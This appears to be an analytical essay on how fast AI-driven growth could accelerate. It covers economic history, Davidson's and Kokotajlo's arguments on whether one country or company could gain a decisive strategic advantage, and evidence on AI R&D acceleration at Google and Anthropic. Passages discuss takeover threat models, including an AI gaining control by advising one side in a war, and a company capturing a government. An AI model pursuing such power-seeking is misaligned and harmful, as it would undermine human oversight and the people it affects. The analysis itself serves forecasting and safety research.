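In the older figures, growth tripled at about the time cotton mills and steam engines spread, which looks like a break, but in Crafts's figures the tripling took about half a century. Averages over twenty or thirty years can't rule out a smaller jump within a period, but they show nothing like the hundredfold jump between Hanson's modes. Most of the growth between 1801 and 1831 came from a growing population, and output per head rose by only half a percent a year.

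Small differences in annual growth become large over a century. Output doubles in a hundred years if it grows 0.7% a year, and increases more than sevenfold if it grows 2% a year. According to Roodman, American output per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. That rate multiplies output per head by 5.4 in one century and by about 29 in two, yet few people would have noticed the change from one year to the next.

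Overall growth can accelerate in this way even if no industry's growth rate changes. Suppose a new industry makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 0.7%. Total growth starts at 0.8%. After thirty years, the industry makes up an eighth of the economy and total growth is 1.9%. Christiano thought AI might have a similar effect. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it might add five percentage points to annual growth by the time it reached a tenth of the total, and ten points a year or two later. He thought this would probably still count as a slow takeoff by his test.

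Kremer's theory that people are the source of ideas doesn't by itself explain why Britain industrialized before China, which had far more people. Kremer's answer is that technology spreads between countries, so his theory applies to the world as a whole. Belgium was richer than Zaire, despite having fewer people, because it was better able to use inventions from everywhere. This defends the theory as an account of world growth, but other causes must then explain when and where the Industrial Revolution happened, and those causes might have changed suddenly.

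Hanson also claims that successive transitions shared their gains more widely. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he attributed this mainly to easier trade and leaks of information. Other human species died out as modern humans spread, but many foragers could take up farming, and countries that did not help invent the steam engine could buy one. Britain never produced close to half of the world's output. The pattern is encouraging, but it is based on very few cases, and farmers and industrial powers often took land by force from people who had not caught up. The pattern also depends on the spread of technology and information, which a secretive AI project would try to prevent.

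### Why growth stopped accelerating

For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. In the twentieth century, better technology stopped speeding up population growth, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Average births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's model can account for this if population adjusts slowly to better technology, so that incomes rise above subsistence. Once incomes are high enough, further increases reduce population growth. Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones.

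In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for about 150 years. Charles Jones's research equation offers an explanation. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the extra researchers offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and technology grows at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 2, 4% more researchers each year would keep technology growing at 2% a year.

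Roodman concludes that steady growth may be a temporary departure from acceleration, or a stage on the way to stagnation. He notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person hardly changed. The number of researchers could keep rising quickly because a larger share of people went into research and more countries took part, but neither trend can continue forever.

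Productivity may not even grow by a steady percentage. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it rises by a constant amount each year instead. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% fifty years later. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics and professional forecasts. Over the longer run, the yearly gain in Philippon's model increases around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This third reading of history has more breaks than Hanson's, and they are much smaller. But a model made of straight lines has to represent any acceleration as a sudden bend, so those dates are weak evidence of real jumps.

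AI could restore the broken link between wealth and the number of workers. People have not had more children as the world has grown richer, but they might well build more AI workers. One reader of *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay about this break in the trend, pointed out that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people would no longer be the main limit on growth.

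Suppose output depends on capital K, labor L and technology A:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

If only capital doubles, output rises by 23%, so investment runs into diminishing returns. If AI can do all the work, investors can double labor as well, and output doubles. Reinvesting a fixed share of output then produces exponential growth even without new ideas. If some of the new workers do research, productivity (A) rises too, and growth can become superexponential.

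Roodman studied a more general model in which society reinvests output in technology, capital, population and skills, while natural resources stay fixed. The economy in this model almost never grows steadily and tends either to shrink or to explode. An explosion is hard to prevent even if research gets harder as technology advances. In his example, preventing one would require each doubling of technology to cut what a given amount of research spending achieves by a factor of more than 500, whereas American data suggest a factor of about eight. The result shows how strong the feedback could be, but it assumes that every input except natural resources can keep growing. If AI can't do some essential task, human labor remains a bottleneck and the feedback is weaker. The model also gives no reason to expect a rate jump, because the growth rate would rise as AI took over more of the work.

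### Jumps in single technologies

Individual technologies have jumped more clearly than the economy has. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, examined 38 trends in 21 areas. It measured each jump by how many years early an advance came. If a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year rises by 200 units in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five and is 95 years early. The investigation counted only jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred years large.

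*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps in 20 of the trends it examined. In many cases, the trend before the jump was too irregular for a clear prediction of what should come next. Only 14 of the jumps were both large and clearly outside the previous trend, and ten events caused those 14. The paper describes each event, and the table shows eight of them.

| Event | Before | After |
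|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure 13 meters | 62.5 meters |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | largest earlier ship | about five times as heavy |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | short message took over a week | 98 words took 16 hours |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | shell reached about 1 mile up | 25 miles |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | fastest ocean liner | about four times as fast |
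| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | at most about twice the power of TNT by weight | about 4,500 times |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 14 hours | 24 minutes |
| New superconductor, 1987 | worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero | over 90 degrees |

The other two events were a second transatlantic cable, which replaced the first after it failed, and the George Washington Bridge, which had an unusually long span. Large, clear jumps appeared in 32% of the trends, but that share is probably too high for technology in general because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

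Several of the events involved a threshold. Airplanes gradually gained speed and range, but their speed couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. By then they were far faster than ships. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass of material, much as Fermi's reactor needed each neutron to produce, on average, one more.

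Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as size or speed, than in broader measures. Features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and all other measures averaged 0.7. Some record-breaking machines were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons changed the world, but it is unclear whether they made explosive power cheaper at first.

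Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the curve that people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had followed something closer to a curve that reaches infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Hanson and Roodman disagree about economic history for the same reason, since growth that breaks an exponential trend may fit one in which the growth rate itself rises.

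These are mostly jumps in the level of a technology rather than in its rate of progress. A ship can be five times as heavy as any other without making the next ship easier to build. Still, Grace found that the two kinds of jump often occur together. Progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the trends, and 14 of those changes coincided with a jump in level. After the superconductor discoveries of the late 1980s, for instance, the record temperature rose by an average of 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace called the link a quick observation that needed checking, and she did not know whether the pace usually changed at once or over several years.

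The study's AI trends were smoother. Ratings of the best chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image-recognition accuracy when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012. Two trends are too few to show how AI usually progresses, and the image data covered only a couple of years before AlexNet. The overall speed of AI research depends on many technologies, so it would be less likely to jump than a single feature such as a ship's size. It could still jump if AI had to pass a threshold before it was useful for research, as airplanes had to pass one before they could cross the Atlantic.

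## Could gradual growth let one country or company outgrow all others?

Growth that speeds up gradually can still be very unequal. If an economy's growth rate rises with its size, as it did in Kremer's and Roodman's models of history, the largest economy grows fastest, and a small lead can become overwhelming without a jump in the growth rate. Tom Davidson made this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. He asked whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone, and called his conclusions tentative.

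### Two economies on the same curve

When two economies grow by the same percentage every year, their relative sizes don't change. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow by 2% a year, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson thinks AI that can do both mental and physical work could end this pattern by letting countries turn output into more labor. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. To illustrate the effect, he used the equation

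Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. As in Kremer's model, r is 2, so the percentage growth rate doubles whenever output doubles.

Suppose a leading country starts with an output of 1 and its follower with 0.9. The table shows the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's under this equation, and under the general equation with lower values of r.

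| Leader's output | Follower's output, r = 2 | Ratio, r = 2 | Ratio, r = 1.5 | Ratio, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 112 | 7.3 | 1.1 |

When r is 2, a leader that starts out 11% larger than its rival is twelve times as large as the rival by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold. When r is 1.5, close to Roodman's estimate from history, it is only 2.4 times as large. A small lead therefore becomes decisive only if the feedback is strong or growth continues for a very long time.

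The growth rate never jumps in this example. If the leader starts out growing by 3% a year and r is 2, it takes 30 years to grow tenfold, and by then it is growing by 30% a year. Three years later it is a hundred times its original size. The follower is always 3.7 years behind the leader, but the leader grows much more in 3.7 years at the end than at the beginning.

Davidson gives a similar example. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow by about 3% a year, the larger country is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating curve, the larger country stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

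### Trade and suppliers

These examples assume each country grows entirely on its own. Countries that trade with one another share many of their gains, so Davidson thinks the size of a trading bloc matters more than that of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. With r at 2, the American share would fall below 5% by the time the rest of the world had grown tenfold.

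A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs more than half of world output first. If it started with 60% and the rest of the world formed a single bloc, its share would rise to 86% after it grew tenfold and 98% after it grew a hundredfold. Real rivals might do worse, since quarrels and trade barriers would keep them from growing like a single economy.

Davidson considers it plausible that AI could give the United States more than half of world output. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. A bloc made up of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produces slightly more than half.

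The comparison with Britain only weakly supports such a rapid rise. Over four centuries, Britain had to outgrow the rest of the world by only about half a percentage point a year to increase its share of the world economy eightfold, and that share was tiny at the start and still small at the end. The early figures are also uncertain. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, warns that Angus Maddison's widely used estimates of world output contain a lot of "guesstimation" for the years before 1870. The bloc of allies is a stronger example because it needs no such rise, but its members would have to act together throughout the process.

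Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential goods. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make such chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and it could make up the loss in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or about 11 days if it doubled every week.

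Cutting off trade works only if the leader loses proportionally no more output than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 55% of world output and loses two-thirds of its production, while the rest of the world loses only half. Its share falls to 45%, and the others can outgrow it. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. The leader would replace foreign suppliers one at a time, so its output would keep rising, though more slowly than with full trade. It might also threaten to stop trading to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead while trade continued.

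### Diffusion and the danger of a precedent

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century, partly by adopting existing technology. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power for reasoning. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to its AI, others can also train their own models on the AI's answers, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

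A government could try to stop this, but it would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Britain tried to keep its new industrial machinery and skills at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took them abroad. Davidson also doubts that Americans would want to exclude other democracies from trade and make everyone poorer, including themselves, to dominate the world.

He expects much of the new physical technology to appear outside the leading country in any case, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by advising a German manufacturer on how to use its existing machines to build robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to give this advice, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit.

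The leader might still limit diffusion in two situations. A small group that seized power in the United States could use obedient AI systems to control what companies sold abroad. Or a group of allies could shut out authoritarian countries for security or ideological reasons. American restrictions on AI chip exports are an early step toward this.

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose a hundred people each control 1% of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't think this fear would always stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

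He concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. The lead might also be temporary, because a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing and the others could catch up. The leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the remaining energy could stay dominant even after everyone had the same technology.

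### Could one company do it?

A company would start with far less than a country. Davidson supposes that it first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Nearly all the world's useful mental work would soon depend on its systems. The company would still need factories, machines and other physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion worth, roughly four times its annual output.

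No company could buy that much. But suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that could build copies of themselves, and had nine months before a competitor developed equally good AI. If this capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion at the end, more than the rest of the world's. (The calculation assumes that everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.)

Monthly doubling would be more than 200 times as fast as the world economy's latest doubling, which took 19 years. Davidson originally bet against it because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that pace, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight years.

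Davidson later revised this part of the essay, and now thinks the calculation should start just after a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing new chips. The company's AI would then be much better at designing robots, so very fast doubling is more plausible. The doubling time also doesn't have to be a month from the start. If it began at 2.4 months and halved with every three doublings, the company would still pass $400 trillion in about nine months, and its growth rate would climb without a jump. Davidson still thinks that a company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

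One obstacle is that the company would need help from others. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have knowledge and machines that would take months or years to replace, and they could demand a large share of the gains or wait for a second AI company to offer better terms. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene, since factories that can make robots can also make weapons. However, a company can coordinate its staff and sales more easily than a country can, so it might be better at keeping its technology to itself.

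In the online discussion that Grace led in 2014, Christiano suggested that a company might also gain power if something it already owned became far more important. If it had most of the world's capacity for AI research, and that capacity suddenly became the world's most valuable resource, its share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%. Christiano thought this unlikely, partly because investors who saw it coming would bid up the price in advance. In this scenario, the value of the company's assets would jump without any jump in the rate of improvement, because its productive capacity would not have grown.

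### How much is a short lead worth?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if many projects shared in a gradual takeoff. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. During the industrial era, he reasoned, a country thirty years ahead of all others could have conquered the world, because a few modern warships could have destroyed whole fleets from a generation before. If progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it is a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

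Kokotajlo thought technology companies often had leads of that length and could keep them. Leaks and spying depend largely on people, who would not become ten or a hundred times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Investors were also willing to fund AI companies through years of losses, so a project might not have to reveal its methods by selling products. It could combine its own secret discoveries with everything that others published, so it would not have to out-innovate the whole world, contrary to Hanson's claim. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

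He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, its rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secrets put the company only about five weeks ahead.

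Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars speeding up on a ramp. The distance between them grows, but if one started three seconds behind, it stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a wind pushing both cars, and if most of the projects' progress comes from it, the gap in seconds shrinks.

The correction greatly weakens the original argument. As progress speeds up, each month of lead becomes more valuable, but a company that relies mainly on public research leads by fewer months, so the two effects roughly cancel. To turn a one-year lead into the equivalent of thirty years, the company would have to produce much of the acceleration itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. He added that a company might not need to defeat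 a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and political campaigns.

His point about the slow pace of leaks still held after the correction, and in 2025 he raised it against Davidson's case for diffusion. If a country's technology advances a hundred times as fast as usual, foreign engineers will still need months to reverse-engineer its products, which will be obsolete by then. As AI systems replace human researchers, fewer people will also be able to leak secrets.

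Davidson answered that the foreign engineers would have AI too. Copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up inventing more than copying. If copying speeds up as much as inventing, the leader's advantage stays the same. But if copying still takes six months when the leader's output doubles every month, the leader's output will be 64 times the copier's.

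The answer therefore depends on how good the copiers' AI is. Davidson conceded that during a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Copiers with older AI would struggle to keep up. But he expects the software gains to run out eventually, after which others would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, these others would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial booms to overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the useful physical capital before the others caught up.

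### When do early leads last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, examines the same question with a mathematical model. It compares a leading group of countries with a following one and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. The followers usually shrink each gap by copying and investing, but the gaps also enlarge one another. Countries use better AI more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

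Suppose hardware is plentiful, and the gaps in quality and use are equal and would each shrink by 20% a year if nothing else happened. If each gap also adds a tenth of its own size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year and the followers catch up. If each adds three-tenths, both grow by 10% a year. The lead then keeps widening even though the followers never stop copying, and even though the AI does not improve itself. (The gaps are logarithms, so when one doubles, a fourfold lead becomes a sixteenfold lead.)

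Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with random values for the strength of each effect and head starts of three months to two years. The followers caught up in about 20% of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leaders' income per person reached a hundred times the followers' within twenty years. Of those runs, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress, in which a lead in AI quality directly widens that lead. The other 4% came almost entirely from leaders reinvesting their extra income in hardware.

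These percentages depend heavily on which values the model allowed, so they are not forecasts. Five-eighths of the range for self-reinforcement was positive, and in this model a positive value always makes the lead grow without limit, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were certain to diverge. In the remaining 1,500 or so, the followers caught up in more than half, and only about one run in twenty produced a hundredfold gap. The results support Davidson's view that diffusion can be enough to keep others competitive, unless AI progress reinforces itself inside the leading bloc faster than it spreads.

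The length of the head start mattered less than the strength of the feedback. When investment responded quickly to new opportunities, increasing the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but hardly changed the share in which the followers caught up. A longer head start mostly made a growing gap become extreme sooner.

Sytsma also tested what the followers could do once the leaders were five times as rich. The strongest policy limited the leaders' access to chips, their construction of new infrastructure and what they learned from using AI. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but only 12% of the cases with it. Policies worked better when the followers adopted them earlier.

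The model leaves out changes in alliances and most political responses. It also assumes that copying doesn't become easier as the gap widens, although a country that is far behind often has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up did become easier, the gap might level off, perhaps at a very large size, instead of growing forever as it does in the model.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

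A group can also take control without first outgrowing anyone. The Aztec and Inca empires each had millions of inhabitants, yet small Spanish forces conquered both. In 1519 Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro later attacked the Inca Empire with a similarly small force. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how his men ambushed the emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby. They collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed him in 1533 and took the city of Cuzco the same year.

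A participant in Grace's reading group proposed the conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, and said that two such victories could hardly be a fluke. Others objected that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán before the city fell, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the disease as much credit for the victory as Spanish weapons and strategy. Many local people also joined the Spaniards because they wanted to overthrow their rulers, so the armies were far larger than a few hundred men.

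Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a world war and ending up in control afterward. He also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have faced vastly larger forces. One critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people may lose nearly all of its ability to organize a defense. In Kokotajlo's third example, disease had not weakened the opponents. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had captured important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 with about a thousand European soldiers. But he did not conquer any empires, and Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, after they had better protection against malaria.

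The conquests are good evidence that a small group does not need half the world's output to take over a much larger society. They are weaker evidence that a small technological lead is enough, because disease and local wars contributed so much to the Europeans' victories. The conquests also depended on long isolation, since Europeans had developed guns and steel gradually, over centuries without contact with the Aztecs and Incas, who then faced the whole difference at once. AI companies sell to the same customers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so one of them could surprise the others in a similar way only if it kept a large advance secret.

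Some modern governments also have nuclear weapons, a defense that the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have considered this.

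AI might help a leading country find and destroy a rival's weapons before the rival could use them. But in an interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his coauthor Nikita Lalwani argued that the leading country could almost never be certain of success, because it can't test a first strike on the real target. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, though the computer networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be easier to attack. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 400 warheads, 20 would remain. A country that produced nearly all of the world's output might eventually build defenses good enough to stop those 20. But its rivals would see it growing for years before then, and could use that time to add more weapons or threaten to use the ones they had.

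## Do measurements of AI research show a jump?

AI systems now write most of the code at the laboratories that build them, so some self-improvement is already under way. Researchers can look for its effect on the pace of progress, which they often track with an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Suppose such an index rose by 10 points a year before AI took over much of the work. The table shows four ways the index might move after that.

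| What happens next | Points gained in year 1 | Points gained in year 2 | Points per year by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One model scores 10 points above the trend, then the old pace resumes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The pace doubles overnight | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The pace climbs steadily, doubling in the first year | 15 | 25 | 30 |

The overnight doubling is a jump in the rate of progress. The doubling and the steady climb both add 40 points in two years, but at the end of the climb progress is 50% faster than after the doubling. Anyone who compares only the first and last scores will miss this difference.

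AI could be contributing to research even if the pace stayed constant. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research labor to keep up its pace, and AI might supply the extra labor. Christiano's argument implies the steady climb, because mediocre automation should speed up research a little before good automation speeds it up a lot. Yudkowsky's argument allows for a sharp break, but at a threshold that AI may not have reached yet, so an unbroken trend in 2026 would be only weak evidence against it. As Ord showed, a few years of measurements can't establish whether growth will be singular.

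### The break that came with reasoning models

One break in the trend came before AI did much research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

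Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. In older technologies, AI Impacts often found the same combination of a jump in level and a change of pace. But several smoothly accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the data don't rule out a gradual speed-up.

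The measure that showed no acceleration uses unusual programming problems. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

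Self-improvement probably had little to do with this break. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and in October of that year AI wrote only a quarter of Google's new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share reached half by the fall of 2025 and three-quarters in 2026. If automation speeds up research, the effect should be clearest late in this period.

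### Google's steady index

By September 2026, AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt reported in October that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

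AI can write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If coding is 30% of the work of developing a model, and AI does all of it instantly, the whole project goes only 1.43 times as fast. Coding is only one of many tasks in AI research. Epoch AI lists more than sixty, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

People were also still involved in most of Google DeepMind's coding. Only 11.9% of proposed changes were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions and wrote none of the code. The remaining 88.1% may exaggerate how much work people did, because it would include a change that took only three short messages.

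On November 29, by contrast, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This meant AI was helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's remark can be consistent with the October report. If progress would have slowed without AI, AI could be a major factor in recent gains even though the pace stayed the same. AI's contribution may also have grown since September. But the October report is the better evidence, because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of a faster pace. Releasing models more often is not the same as improving them faster, since a company can divide the same progress among more releases.

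### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic let staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, work at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to look for acceleration in its AI research and development. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

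METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes scores for models the company had not released.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
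| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6, bringing it to 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But it thought AI was less important to the acceleration in late 2025 and could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

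Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the main conclusion. One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section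 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic also reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). The estimate uses standard economic models and assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

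A simple model gives a similar result. It assumes that coding is about a third of the job, so research output grows as the cube root of the amount of code, and eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Even if each researcher's output has doubled, progress will be less than twice as fast if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

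### A jump or a climb?

Even if Anthropic's pace did double, this doesn't show that it doubled suddenly. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at the company's public models could see a single step up in ability with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models don't fit this pattern, because they kept improving faster than the old trend.

Progress could still have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's data and found that it fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Mythos belonged to a family of larger models than its predecessors, so part of its advance might have come from size instead of better research.

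A steady climb may also fit the data. If the pace rose evenly from its old level after October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that level over the next year, it would have reached about 2.8 times the old level by the end of those twelve months. Anthropic's current pace could therefore be well above METR's estimate if there was no jump. The data cover only a few models, released or tested at irregular intervals, which is too little to choose confidently between these curves.

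Google's and Anthropic's results are also hard to compare. The companies use different indexes, and Google assessed itself, while METR is independent but couldn't publish its best evidence. The share of code that AI writes doesn't explain the difference in results, because Huxiu puts it at 80% to 90% for Anthropic and OpenAI, about the same as at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may use AI more effectively for the parts of research that limit its progress, or Google may be getting just enough help from AI to offset the growing difficulty of its research.

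*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks. Huxiu's article argues that physical limits will slow the process, because training a large model takes months and building a data center takes years.

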